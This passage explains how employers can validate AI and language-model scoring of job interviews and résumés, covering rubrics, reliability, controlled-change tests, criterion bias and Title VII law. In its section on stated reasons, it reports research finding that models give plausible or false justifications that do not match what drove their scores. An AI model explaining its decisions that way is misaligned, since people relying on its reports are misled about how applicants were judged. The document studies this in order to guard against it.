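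On the ability task, the team's model of the interviews put 34 of the 64 people in the right category, compared with 26 for the organisers' model. A simple model that used only gender, age, education and work experience got 37 right. Hung and colleagues concluded that background variables probably provide a shortcut in these data and warned against treating the interview model's accuracy as evidence that it measures ability.

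A difference of three people could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that interviews contain less information than background variables. But a model given the full recordings could pick up education or age from what people say and how they look, and its accuracy would then depend little on the reasoning in their answers. An employer can run the same comparison on its own data by fitting a model to background variables alone and measuring how much adding the interview improves its predictions.

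## Language models that score against a written rubric

A general-purpose language model can score an interview answer without any training on past applicants, so the telephone company doesn't need a thousand old interviews and the supervisor ratings that followed. The company gives the model the question, the transcript and a *rubric*, a written description of what earns each score. The model returns a score and usually a short explanation. For résumés, a list of the job's requirements can replace the rubric.

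### From a line of the job analysis to an instruction

The company's experts defined patience as "keeps an even tone and lets callers finish, even when they repeat themselves", and linked it most strongly to calming angry customers. An instruction based on that line might read:

> Score the applicant's patience with customers from 1 to 5, using only the transcript. Give 5 if the applicant describes letting the customer finish and then responding to what the customer said. Give 3 if the applicant describes letting the customer finish but giving a standard reply. Give 1 if the applicant describes interrupting, arguing or hanging up. Quote the words that support the score. If the answer does not show how the applicant listened, write "not enough evidence".

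The rubric omits the even tone in the definition because a transcript doesn't record tone. The score therefore doesn't cover the whole definition, but anyone who compares the rubric with the definition can see which part is missing.

*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes such a tool for an undergraduate research programme. Its developers found that the model scored more consistently when the rubric described each level as observable behaviour rather than a general impression. Asking the model for a quotation with every score helped human reviewers most, because they could check the quotation without rereading the whole application. These are practical impressions, since the developers compared the model's scores with human scores only informally.

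Experts can judge the statements in a rubric directly. Three abilities with five levels each make 15 statements, so ten experts who spend 20 seconds on each need 50 minutes in total, compared with 278 hours for the interview model's features. The experts can also improve the rubric. For example, an experienced agent might point out that agents have to interrupt a caller who starts reading out a card number on a recorded line, so interrupting should not always get a score of 1.

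This is a good argument for content relevance, and probably the best one available for any machine-scored answer. But it supports only the rubric, and the company uses the model's score. The complaint test's key fixes each applicant's score, whereas a rubric is only part of the model's input, and the model turns that input into a score through internal vectors that no panel can review. The model is more like a supervisor who receives a rating scale, since the company would still want to know whether the supervisor follows it.

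*Preventing escalation in customer service* describes a training tool for call-centre staff. Experienced practitioners helped design the feedback, but the language model GPT-4o produced the performance scores. The paper makes no claim that the feedback is valid as measurement, because nobody had compared the scores with experts' ratings. Vendors can make stronger claims. HireVue advertises an agent that turns a job description into an interview script, and says its research shows that the agent understands what matters for the job. An employer would still need its own experts to check the script against the job analysis.

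### When the stated reason is not the cause

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 2 for patience and explains that the applicant "did not respond to what the customer said". That explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what lowered the score. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) cites research showing that a language model can give a plausible explanation that does not reflect the factors behind its output.

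In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of résumés with equal qualifications. Some explanations described the two applicants as equally qualified but then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also reports that models' justifications often don't match their decisions.

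A quotation is easier to check than a reason, because software can search for it in the transcript. In Alsayed's final test, 608 of 648 judgements passed this check and six failed, while the rest didn't need a quotation or had none to verify. But a real quotation can still be irrelevant, and finding "I let her finish" in the transcript doesn't show that it raised the score.

The company can test a stated reason for a score by changing the answer. If the stated reason for a 2 is that the applicant didn't respond to the customer's complaint, the company can add a sentence that responds to it and score the answer again several times. If the score stays at 2, the missing response did not cause the low score, or at least was not the only cause.

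The prompt can also lead the model to weigh factors it doesn't mention. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) asked a model to rate the probability that a recruiter would hire a freelancer. The paper warns that this wording might make the model consider whether the freelancer would accept the project, which isn't evidence of the quality of their work. "How likely are we to hire this person?" is a similarly poor question for the telephone company to ask, because an accurate forecast would include the recruiters' biases.

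Personality labels leave even more room for interpretation. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, point out that an applicant's account of organising a team project might count as extraversion under one set of interview questions and as conscientiousness under another. They gave three language models the trait definitions and examples that people had rated in a different interview study. Compared with the best method that used no such examples, this cut the average squared error by 43.8% when examples from one dataset were used to score the other, and by 17.0% in the reverse direction. The rated examples evidently helped the models apply definitions that left a lot open to interpretation.

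*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* tested a chatbot that asks applicants about past behaviour. Its scores agreed moderately with human ratings but did not separate the traits well. Much the same was true of the trained models for recorded interviews. There was some evidence that scores from language models given only instructions predicted work-related outcomes beyond what personality questionnaires predicted. Short answers with little context limited the accuracy of these scores.

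A rubric that rewards described behaviour can also reward applicants who exaggerate, because an invented story can describe that behaviour perfectly. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* reports that an AI agent popular in industry scored applicants who exaggerated as highly as those who earnestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators who watched the videos generally gave the exaggerators lower scores. Applicants exaggerated less when the researchers explained how the AI would evaluate them. Hickman, Liff and colleagues (2025) also compared how people fake questionnaires, interviews scored by people and interviews scored by AI. For the telephone company, a simple safeguard would be a follow-up question about details, such as the amount of the refund and who approved it.

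### The same answer, scored again

Unlike most older interview software, a language model can score the same answer differently each time, so the company has to measure how much the scores vary.

Published estimates of how consistently a model scores the same answer vary widely. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, in *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), had nine models rate ten interview answers on a scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", with 10 to 50 repetitions. Reliability across repetitions ranged from .16 to .85, depending on the model. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored 996 short answers three times each, and the reliability of a single run was between .94 and .98.

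Part of the difference probably comes from the answers. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from a popular collection of model answers, so all ten were supposed to be good. Reliability falls when the answers are alike. Suppose repeated scores for one answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the answers really differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is

1² / (1² + 0.3²) = 0.92

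If they differ by only 0.2 points, it is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.31 with the same model. The second figure is more relevant when the company chooses among applicants who have passed two earlier stages.

The prompt may also have contributed. Zhu and colleagues gave the models five labels without defining them, and 77% of all ratings were "Leaning Hire". Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but not errors the model makes every time. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five runs raises a reliability of 0.34 to 0.72.

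Changing the model is a bigger risk, because it can change every score at once. On questions about conflict and tough feedback, GPT-5.4-pro always gave "Leaning No Hire" and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini always gave "Leaning Hire". Zhu and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only .25 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro across the ten answers, while some models from different companies reached .87. With ten answers, the confidence interval for the .25 correlation runs from about −.45 to .76, so the ranking result is much less certain than the difference in severity.

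A shift in severity is harmless if the company only ranks applicants, but not if it uses a cut-off. Roy and colleagues found the cut-off out of 100 that best matched each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject. It was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for two others. An applicant with 60 would pass with the first two and fail with the others. The company should therefore keep a fixed set of answers that its experts have scored, and have any new version score them before accepting it. The developers of the tool for the research programme had to revisit their scored examples for this reason.

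Rewording the prompt, within limits, seems to matter less than changing the form of the question. Castleman and colleagues got similar results with all three versions of their prompts. But when Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés and asked for the stronger one, all four chose it significantly more often when it came second. Two chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that compares applicants in pairs should run each pair in both orders and treat a conflicting result as a tie.

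Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) studied how the model, the prompt and the design of the evaluation influence interview scores. All these choices are part of the assessment, and a technical report that gives only the rubric leaves out most of them.

### Missing evidence and bad evidence

Two applicants describe how they handled an angry customer. One says, "I told her to stop shouting and read her the rules." The other says, "I sorted it out and she was happy." The first answer describes poor practice, while the second doesn't reveal how the applicant treated the customer and may come from an excellent agent who gives short answers. If a model can only choose a score from 1 to 5, with no option for insufficient evidence, it will tend to score both answers low.

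Alsayed's paper, from November 2026, proposes a way to keep these cases apart. Each competency has three criteria. For each criterion, a language model decides whether the answer contains positive evidence, negative evidence or not enough of either, and software checks that the supporting quotation really appears in the answer. The rule is then:

- If any criterion has verified negative evidence, the recommendation is not to advance the applicant.
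- If all three have verified positive evidence, the recommendation is to advance.
- In every other case, the system withholds a recommendation.

An average would not distinguish bad practice from silence. Suppose an applicant scores 4, 4 and 1 on a four-point scale. The average is 3.0, which was enough to advance under the simple scoring method that Alsayed used for comparison. Under the new rule, the applicant fails if the 1 was given for bad practice and gets no recommendation if it was given for silence.

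Alsayed also had a model write every answer in three styles, including a conversational one and a concise one, to check whether wording affected the recommendation. If the three versions contained the same evidence, the system kept its recommendation only when all three produced the same one.

The final test used 216 invented answers from software engineering, customer support and operations. Alsayed compared the recommendations with reference decisions that came mostly from AI annotation:

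| Method | Answers with a recommendation | Recommendations that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 71% | 3 of 154 |
| Evidence labels | 93% | 9 of 200 |
| Evidence labels with checked quotations | 90% | 8 of 195 |
| The same, with agreement across three wordings | 85% | 7 of 184 |

The simple average had the fewest disagreements, partly because it withheld a recommendation most often. The full method did better than evidence labels alone by two cases, too few to mean much. Most of the disagreements involved answers that Alsayed had designed to contain too little evidence, and in six cases the evidence labels led to an unsupported recommendation to advance. So the models sometimes treated a vague answer as a good one, even with instructions to look for this problem.

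The wording condition worked better in an earlier round than in the final test. In the earlier round it withheld 26 recommendations, 11 of which disagreed with the reference. A random choice of 26 would have included only three or four that disagreed. In the final test it withheld 11, of which one disagreed. The other ten came from five sets of answers in which two versions led to "advance" and the third to no recommendation, so a single doubtful version blocked two recommendations that matched the reference.

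The answers were synthetic, and the same family of models wrote them and did most of the reference annotation, so the study can't show that the rule improves hiring. Meaning was also hard to hold constant. Alsayed asked for three versions with the same content, but only 46 of the 72 sets in the final test were annotated as equivalent. A real applicant gives one answer, so an employer would have to generate and check the other versions.

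The rule also needs a next step for applicants who receive no recommendation. If the telephone company puts them all at the bottom of the list, it has rejected them for saying too little. It could instead ask one more question ("What did you do while she was shouting?") or pass the recording to a supervisor. Alsayed similarly argues that withholding a score may only move the uncertainty elsewhere unless there is a defined route to more evidence and a person responsible for the reassessment.

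### Changing one thing at a time

The company can't read the model's scoring rule, but it can change an answer and see whether the score moves as it should. For the patience score, it might make these changes to a good answer:

| Change to the transcript | What should happen to the patience score |
|---|---|
| "I let her finish" becomes "I talked over her" | It falls |
| Delete everything about listening | The model reports "not enough evidence" |
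| Improve the explanation of the charge | No change, though the score for explaining rises |
| "Her" becomes "him" | No change |
| Add three sentences about the office | No change |
| Put the same content in plainer English | No change |

The agents can help write the changes because they know what a small but serious lapse in patience looks like. This uses their knowledge better than having them rate features. Scores vary between runs, so the company should score each version several times and use many answers.

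Castleman and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on résumés. They took 186 real job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications for each. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A screening model saw two résumés and could choose one or decline to choose. The researchers also made pairs with equal qualifications that differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender, where the right response was to decline. The table shows five of the nine models, with a range where results depended on which model had written the résumés:

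| Screening model | Chose the better résumé, one qualification apart | Chose the better résumé, three apart | Declined to choose between equals (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Models need to be tested on both equal and unequal pairs, because a model that always declined to choose would score 100% in the last column. Llama 3.3 70B did very well on equal pairs, but it declined so often that it missed about half of the small real differences. For most of the nine models, over 90% of the errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose. A refusal does less harm than choosing the weaker applicant if a person then looks at the pair.

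Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on real résumés from an online forum. The models also did slightly worse when résumés differed in soft skills, such as curiosity, than when they differed in education (81% against 85%). That matters for patience, which is closer to a soft skill than to education. Newer models may well do better.

When the researchers forced a choice between equally matched candidates, models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested had favoured names associated with White people, so an employer can't infer the direction of a model's bias from earlier research.

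Castleman and colleagues call the first of these measures "criterion validity", but it shows only whether a model responds to qualifications in the advertisement. It uses no job outcomes, so it can't show whether people with those qualifications do the job better. The researchers describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient.

Roy and colleagues tested rubrics directly, using four more recent models and 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs in India. One format asked the model to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for removed required qualifications ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro down to 26% for MiniMax-M3. Some misses may reflect incomplete edits, since a résumé can still hint at a skill after the main sentence about it is removed. Even so, a panel could approve every line of such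 a rubric without learning that a model marks most of the missing qualifications as present.

Changes to a résumé's qualifications showed up more clearly in overall scores from 0 to 100 than in yes-or-no decisions. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0, a version without three required qualifications 59.5, and a version with three preferred qualifications added 81.2. The model still shortlisted all three versions every time, so an employer that saw only the decisions would have concluded that the qualifications made no difference.

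Controlled changes can also reveal *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour text that it wrote. This is a practical concern now that many applicants use language models to write their applications. Suppose half the applicants use the same model as the company, both halves are equally skilled, and the model scores its own writing half a standard deviation higher. If the company invites the top fifth, it will invite about 27% of the applicants who used its model and 13% of the rest.

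Castleman and colleagues used résumés written by both Claude and Gemini, partly out of concern that a model might favor its own writing. When two résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 87% of the time on Claude's résumés and 93% on Gemini's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 82% and 88% of the time. Both models were six points more accurate on Gemini's résumés, so neither had a particular advantage on its own writing. However, each comparison was between two résumés from the same source, so a preference for that source would largely cancel out. To detect self-preference, the company would have to have a person and several models each write up the same set of facts, check that no version has gained or lost a qualification, and compare the scores.

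## Whether prediction can stand in for content relevance

Suppose the telephone company skips the tests with altered answers and looks only at job outcomes. It hires agents without looking at their interview scores, then finds a correlation of 0.30 between those scores and supervisor ratings six months later. It concludes that the model works, so nobody needs to compare its features with the job. The advocacy group Upturn (2018) has called for a vigorous debate about how far such a correlation should count as evidence of validity.

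### The case for a tested correlation

Tippins and colleagues describe one camp of psychologists who think a correlation with a relevant outcome is enough to justify using a predictor, and that the reason for the correlation is only "nice to know". Experts can overlook things that predict performance, so a rule that allows only predictors they recognise as relevant may discard useful information.

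Research on biographical questionnaires supports this view. Developers can score these questionnaires with a rational key, which gives points for answers experts consider relevant, or an empirical key, which gives points for answers that correlated with good performance in earlier data. An empirical key is in effect a simple machine-learned model. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), estimated the average correlation with job performance at .38 for empirical keys and .22 for rational ones. The two averages come from different studies, so differences in questionnaires or jobs may explain part of this large gap.

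Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, concludes that learned predictors can meet the professional and legal principles of hiring. Campion argues that employers can show content relevance as well as correlations, because software can list the features a model scores and their weights, and experts can compare that list with the job's requirements. In one customer service exercise, for example, the scored words included "apologize", "resolve" and "delivery". Even for neural networks, Campion says, software can produce descriptive labels for the features and charts of how much each one matters.

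This works well for words but not for individual embedding dimensions, and someone still has to test any automatic label. Campion also suggests that a manager can understand thousands of text variables in a couple of hours. Two hours for 5,000 variables allows about 1.4 seconds each, which is enough time to notice an absurd word but not to check how applicants use it.

Still, Campion thinks an organisation should always insist on knowing what its model measures, and criticises published studies that don't report this in terms a layperson could understand. Campion and more sceptical writers therefore disagree mostly about how much explanation an employer needs and who has to supply it.

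### Asking why a predictor works

Suppose the theology courses from Tippins and colleagues' example predict success in sales even among people whose data the developer kept out of training. Theology students may have learned to listen and argue well, which would help them sell almost anything. The company may sell mainly to churches, in which case the pattern will end when the company finds other customers. A few theology graduates may have been given a rich sales territory. Or the courses may identify religious applicants. The correlation is the same in all four cases, but an employer should respond to them very differently.

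*Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) makes the related legal argument that if "job related" only means "statistically correlated", every data-mining model passes by definition, since these models use variables because they correlate with some job outcome. Kim asks what explains the correlation. It may reflect a cause and so be a reliable basis for prediction, or it may come from miscoded records, an unrepresentative sample or a variable missing from the model. When a model produces biased outcomes, Kim would require the employer to show that the model is both statistically valid and substantively meaningful.

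Defenders of prediction can fairly answer part of this. The circularity applies only to the data used to fit the model, so a correlation in new applicants is real evidence, because it could have turned out to be zero. An employer can also use a predictor that doesn't cause the outcome, as long as the pattern continues. For example, someone who stayed eight years in their last job may be likely to stay in the next one, although the first stay doesn't cause the second.

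Whether a correlation between taking theology courses and selling well lasts often depends on the reason for it. If the courses teach people to listen, applicants who take them to improve their chances will become better at selling. If the courses only attract people who already listen well, the correlation will weaken once other applicants start enrolling. The employer can't tell from the original correlation which of these will happen.

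Knowing why a predictor works can also give the employer more options. Kim describes how the company Evolv found that the distance between home and work strongly predicts how long employees stay, probably because long commutes wear people out. Evolv left distance out of its hiring model because housing patterns are correlated with race, but Kim points out that an employer could use the finding to offer flexible hours or public transport passes. An employer with only an unexplained score would be unlikely to think of this.

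The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Tippins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which leadership experience predicts managers' performance ratings, but gender does too, because men get and accept more chances to lead. Campion argues that group differences in past data may reflect real differences in skill, and that researchers should presume the data unbiased until someone shows otherwise. Kim would require those who use the models to show that their data are accurate and representative. Kim's approach is more practical in hiring, because a rejected applicant rarely has access to the data needed to test either claim.

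The law review article *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* takes a middle position. It proposes that validity standards focus on whether a procedure rests on the essential and important functions of the job. It also gives little weight to statistical significance in very large datasets. With 40,000 applicants, a correlation of 0.01 is significant at the 5% level, although it accounts for only 0.01% of the variance.

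Asking for a reason to use a predictor may reduce accuracy less than it seems. Campion and Campion note that machine learning may improve little on ordinary regression in large samples, and that it may be most useful for scoring text. Where the loss of accuracy is larger, as the figures for biographical questionnaires suggest, an employer can compromise by having experts choose the items and using data to set the weights.

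### Choosing the criterion

Even an employer that cares only about prediction has to decide what to predict. Kim contrasts hiring with the detection of credit card fraud. A charge is either fraudulent or not, but nobody can look up whether someone is a good employee. A developer has to define "good employee" by something measurable, such as sales, speed or length of stay. That choice can greatly affect who is selected. In the study of Minneapolis teachers, selecting for predicted retention instead of predicted effect on students' achievement produced a quite different group.

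A job analysis helps here by identifying the tasks that matter. In the telephone company's analysis, the most important tasks are calming angry customers and explaining charges, so calls per hour would be a poor criterion on its own. Tippins and colleagues quote the Uniform Guidelines, under which a criterion is relevant to the extent that it represents important work duties, behaviours or outcomes. They note exceptions for outcomes such as turnover and theft, which clearly matter in every job.

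Some training targets are poor records even of what the employer wanted. Campion describes recruiters who skim 100 applications to choose about five to interview. Nobody reads the other 95 closely, yet a model trained on those decisions learns from all 100. Other targets reflect workplace inequalities. Kim argues that if minority employees get less mentoring and therefore fewer promotions, a model trained on that record will incorporate the disparity without correcting for it.

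A small example shows how badly this can go. Let J be an agent's job skill and C an irrelevant trait, such as how close the agent's accent is to the one supervisors prefer. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Real performance, P, also has a variance of 1. It correlates 0.40 with J and has no relation to C. Supervisors notice performance but also reward the accent, so that

rating = P + 0.5C

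A vendor offers a model whose score is J + C. The company could instead use a pure measure of J. The correlations of the vendor's model are

with ratings: (0.40 + 0.5) / (√2 × √1.25) = 0.57

with performance: 0.40 / √2 = 0.28

For the pure measure, the correlation with ratings is 0.40 / √1.25 = 0.36.

| Predictor | Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Correlation with real performance |
|---|---|---|
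| Vendor's model, J + C | .57 | .28 |
| Pure measure of job skill, J | .36 | .40 |

The company sees only the first column, so it will choose the worse predictor. If it hires the top fifth of applicants on the vendor's score, they will perform 0.40 standard deviations above average. The top fifth on job skill would perform 0.56 above average. The applicants hired on the vendor's score will also have accents one standard deviation closer to the one supervisors prefer.

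With unlimited data, a regression that predicts the ratings from J and C gives J a weight of 0.40 and C a weight of 0.50. It gives accent more weight than job skill because those weights best predict these ratings, whether or not the vendor intended it. Collecting more data would only bring the estimates closer to these weights.

A job analysis gives the company a reason to be suspicious, because callers have to understand an agent but nothing on the task list requires a particular accent beyond that. The company can rewrite its rating form around observed behaviour, such as whether the agent explained the charge correctly. It can also check the model against an outcome that supervisors don't judge, such as the share of complaints settled in one call. If the model predicts that outcome much less accurately than it predicts ratings, the ratings may be contaminated. Customer satisfaction scores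 would be a weaker check, because callers may share the supervisors' prejudice.

The same problem complicates the evidence on biographical questionnaires. An empirical key picks up whatever raises the ratings it is fitted to, including bias, while experts can leave an irrelevant item out of a rational key. Some of the gap between .38 and .22 may therefore come from better prediction of ratings rather than of performance, but the averages alone can't show how much.

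### What cross-validation does not cover

When a developer splits the data at random for cross-validation, the people held out come from the same employer and period as the rest, and the same supervisors rated them. In the accent example, the vendor's model would get close to .57 in every held-out group, because the criterion has the same flaw in each.

Suppose another employer whose supervisors don't care about accents buys the model. The correlation between the model's scores and their ratings falls to .28. The vendor's cross-validation was correct, but the result depended on a preference that these supervisors don't share.

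A job can also change after the study. Suppose the telephone company gives simple billing questions to a chatbot, so that agents deal mainly with cancellations, and the correlation between J and performance drops from .40 to .25. The model's correlation with performance falls by more than a third, from .28 to .18. Its correlation with ratings falls only from .57 to .47, because supervisors still reward the accent. A company that monitored the model against ratings would therefore underestimate how much worse it had become at predicting performance.

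Retraining creates a different gap in the evidence. If the old score correlates .30 with performance and the new score correlates .90 with the old one, the new score's correlation with performance could be anywhere from −.15 to .69. It will probably be near .27, but the agreement between versions doesn't establish this.

Applicants also change, for example by using AI to write their answers. In Campion's experience, those who did so were weaker candidates and didn't score well enough to be hired, but those were highly skilled jobs with many applicants per place. Campion warns that in low-skill jobs, AI-written answers may be good enough to hide serious weaknesses, including poor basic language skills. A model trained on answers that people wrote themselves may then score these applicants too highly.

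Test-set results can also be misleading if a developer uses the test set too often. Tippins and colleagues call it suspect to inspect the results of several algorithms and keep the one that looks best. If a developer tries twenty unrelated models with no real validity on the same 200 people, the best will show a correlation of about .13 on average. The developer should test the chosen model once more on people whose data were not used to choose it.

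Holding out the most recent hires, or all the employees of one company, is a harder and more useful test than holding out a random fifth of employees. It can show that a pattern is weakening over time or doesn't hold at another company. But this test won't detect a flawed criterion unless the criterion's bias differs between the training and held-out groups.

Tippins and colleagues list the traditional reasons for revalidating a test: the job has changed, someone has compromised the test, the applicants are substantially different, or the evidence is old. For a learned predictor, a new version of the software should also count as a reason.

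### How large the correlations are

Campion writes that learned predictors do as well as existing hiring procedures or better. The paper describes their correlations as comparable to those of mental ability tests, "about 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected". Readers need to know how 0.20 was corrected to 0.40 to judge this claim.

One correction allows for unreliable ratings, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of .60, a correlation of .20 becomes .26. The rest of the increase to .40 has to come from range restriction, which depends on the ratio

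U = standard deviation among applicants / standard deviation among those studied

Getting from .26 to .40 with the usual formula requires a U of about 1.6.

A ratio that large is realistic if the employer hired people using the test itself. Sackett and colleagues show that hiring the top half on a test shrinks the spread of scores to 0.60 of its original size, which gives a U of 1.67. But most validity studies test current employees, whom the employer hired on some other basis. If that basis correlates .50 with the new test, hiring the top half shrinks the spread only to 0.92 of its original size, and U is 1.09. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection procedures were around .50. For a U of 1.5, the correlation would have to be at least .80.

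They therefore did not correct most studies of current employees for range restriction. Correcting for unreliable ratings had raised the old estimate for ability tests from .28 to .36, and correcting for range restriction had then raised it to .51. The revised estimate is .31.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the revision's reasoning for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected. The size of the correction depends largely on how strongly the original basis for hiring was related to the test, which researchers usually don't know. Sackett and colleagues tried what they considered the largest plausible correction, and it raised the estimate for ability tests only to .34. Others object that the revision doesn't account for job complexity. The old figure of .51 came from jobs of medium complexity, while the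 revised one covers all levels, as the estimates for other procedures do.

The table allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of predictor. The upper rows are averages from Sackett and colleagues. The lower rows are results for automated scores from earlier sections, corrected here only for unreliable ratings, with an assumed reliability of .60.

| Predictor | Evidence | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
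|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 105 studies | .32 | .42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 59 studies | .31 | .40 |
| Biographical questionnaires, empirical key | 128 studies | .30 | .38 |
| Work samples | 54 studies | .26 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 884 studies | .24 | .31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 32 studies | .13 | .19 |
| *Automated scores* | | | |
| Email exercise, coaching score | 157 people | .27 | .35 |
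| HireVue competency scores | 5 organisations | .24 | .31 |
| Spoken scenarios | 290 people | .12 | .15 |
| Written management problems | 260 people | .07 | .09 |

The best automated scores are in the range of ability tests, so that part of the claim has some support. The others are well below that range, and none reaches the average for structured interviews. Each automated result also comes from a single study, and its true value could easily be .10 higher or lower, while the figures for existing procedures are averages from dozens or hundreds of studies. These results don't support a general claim that learned predictors do better than existing procedures.

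The choice of correction can matter as much as the choice of predictor. The corrected figure reported for the spoken scenarios was .23 because it also allowed for range restriction. A buyer comparing one vendor's .23 with another's .12 may be looking at the same result, corrected differently.

Corrections for unreliable ratings can also make a contaminated criterion look better. They treat disagreement between supervisors as error and agreement as true performance. If all supervisors prefer the same accent, the correction counts that preference as true performance and raises the correlation for a model that rewards that accent.

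Correlations also vary a lot between settings, which an average doesn't show. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues estimate an average correlation of .42, with about nine settings in ten above .18. That lower threshold is .26 for empirically keyed questionnaires and about zero for unstructured interviews. There are too few studies of learned predictors to make such an estimate, so an employer that relies on one result from another setting can't tell how typical it is.

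### Carrying evidence to another employer

It's normal for an employer to rely on validation evidence from other companies, since vendors sell the same product to many employers. But Tippins and colleagues describe employers who buy a "sales test" for a sales job and assume that validation at another company applies to theirs. Without its own job analysis, such an employer can't tell whether its salespeople need the skills the test measures. The SIOP Principles, which they quote, say that an analysis of the work can show how similar its requirements are to those of work performed elsewhere.

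Suppose a vendor offers the telephone company an interview model that it validated on 800 agents at an insurance company. The evidence carries over only if several conditions hold:

| Condition | How the company can check it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The original study was sound | Read the technical report, including how the insurer collected its ratings | The insurer's supervisors favoured an accent |
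| The two jobs share their main tasks and requirements | Compare job analyses of both | The insurer's agents explain policies but never handle cancellations |
| Success means the same thing in both jobs | Compare the criteria | The insurer cared mainly about calls per hour |
| The applicants and conditions are similar | Compare backgrounds, devices and the spread of scores | The insurer tested employees in an office, while applicants use their phones |
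| The score is the same | Match the questions and software versions, and rescore a fixed set of answers | The vendor retrained the model after the study |

Two jobs with the same title may have different tasks. Even when their task lists match, some doubt remains, because a model may depend on things that no task list includes.

Knowing why the score correlates with ratings is most useful here. If the company knows that the score measures skill in explaining, it can ask whether its own agents need that skill as much as the insurer's do. If it knows only that the score predicted ratings at the insurer, any difference between the two companies could matter, from the age of the applicants to the habits of the supervisors, and the company has little basis for deciding which ones it can ignore.

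Campion expects a vendor's general product to predict less well than a model built for one organisation, and advises employers to evaluate its accuracy rather than assume it. A company that can't satisfy itself that the conditions hold needs its own study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .24, it would need about 134 agents with both scores and job outcomes. Even then, an observed correlation of .24 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .07 to .39. A company with thirty agents can't run a study that large, so it depends on other people's data for the correlation, and a job analysis is the main evidence it can collect itself.

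## What the law asks an employer to show

A job analysis also matters if a rejected applicant sues. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can break this law without meaning to, because a test applied in the same way to everyone may still reject one group much more often than another. Lawyers call a claim based on such a difference a *disparate-impact* claim.

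### From a group difference to an alternative test

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department unit that advises the rest of the executive branch, sets out how such a claim proceeds under the statute:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
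3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose the telephone company's interview model passes 60 of 200 White applicants (30%) and 20 of 100 Black applicants (20%). Black applicants pass at 67% of the White rate. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. But a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the company could argue that the sample is too small to show adverse impact. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance would not realistically explain the gap.

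The company now has to show that the model is job-related, which it can do with validity evidence. Title VII would not require it to validate the model if there were no group difference to explain.

Less discriminatory alternatives deserve more attention for machine-learned scores than for written tests, because a developer can often build several models with nearly the same accuracy. HireVue stopped using facial features after concluding that they added too little to prediction. If another vendor kept them and they widened a group difference, an applicant could propose the same model without them. The employer would have to use any alternative for all applicants, because since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

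### A power company, a paper mill and two city exams

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a standardised intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

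*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) shows how a validity study can fail in court. Shortly before trial, the company had a psychologist compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court objected that the supervisors had received such vague instructions that nobody could tell what they were judging. The study also relied mainly on experienced White workers in higher-level jobs, although the company used the tests on new applicants. Nobody had analysed which skills the jobs required. A hiring model trained on a general supervisor rating has much the same weakness.

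The most detailed judicial test of content evidence comes from *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), in which the federal appeals court for New York reviewed a police entrance exam. The court looked for five things:

- a suitable job analysis
- reasonable competence in constructing the test
- test content related to the content of the job
- test content representative of the content of the job
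- a scoring system that usefully identifies the applicants who can do the job better

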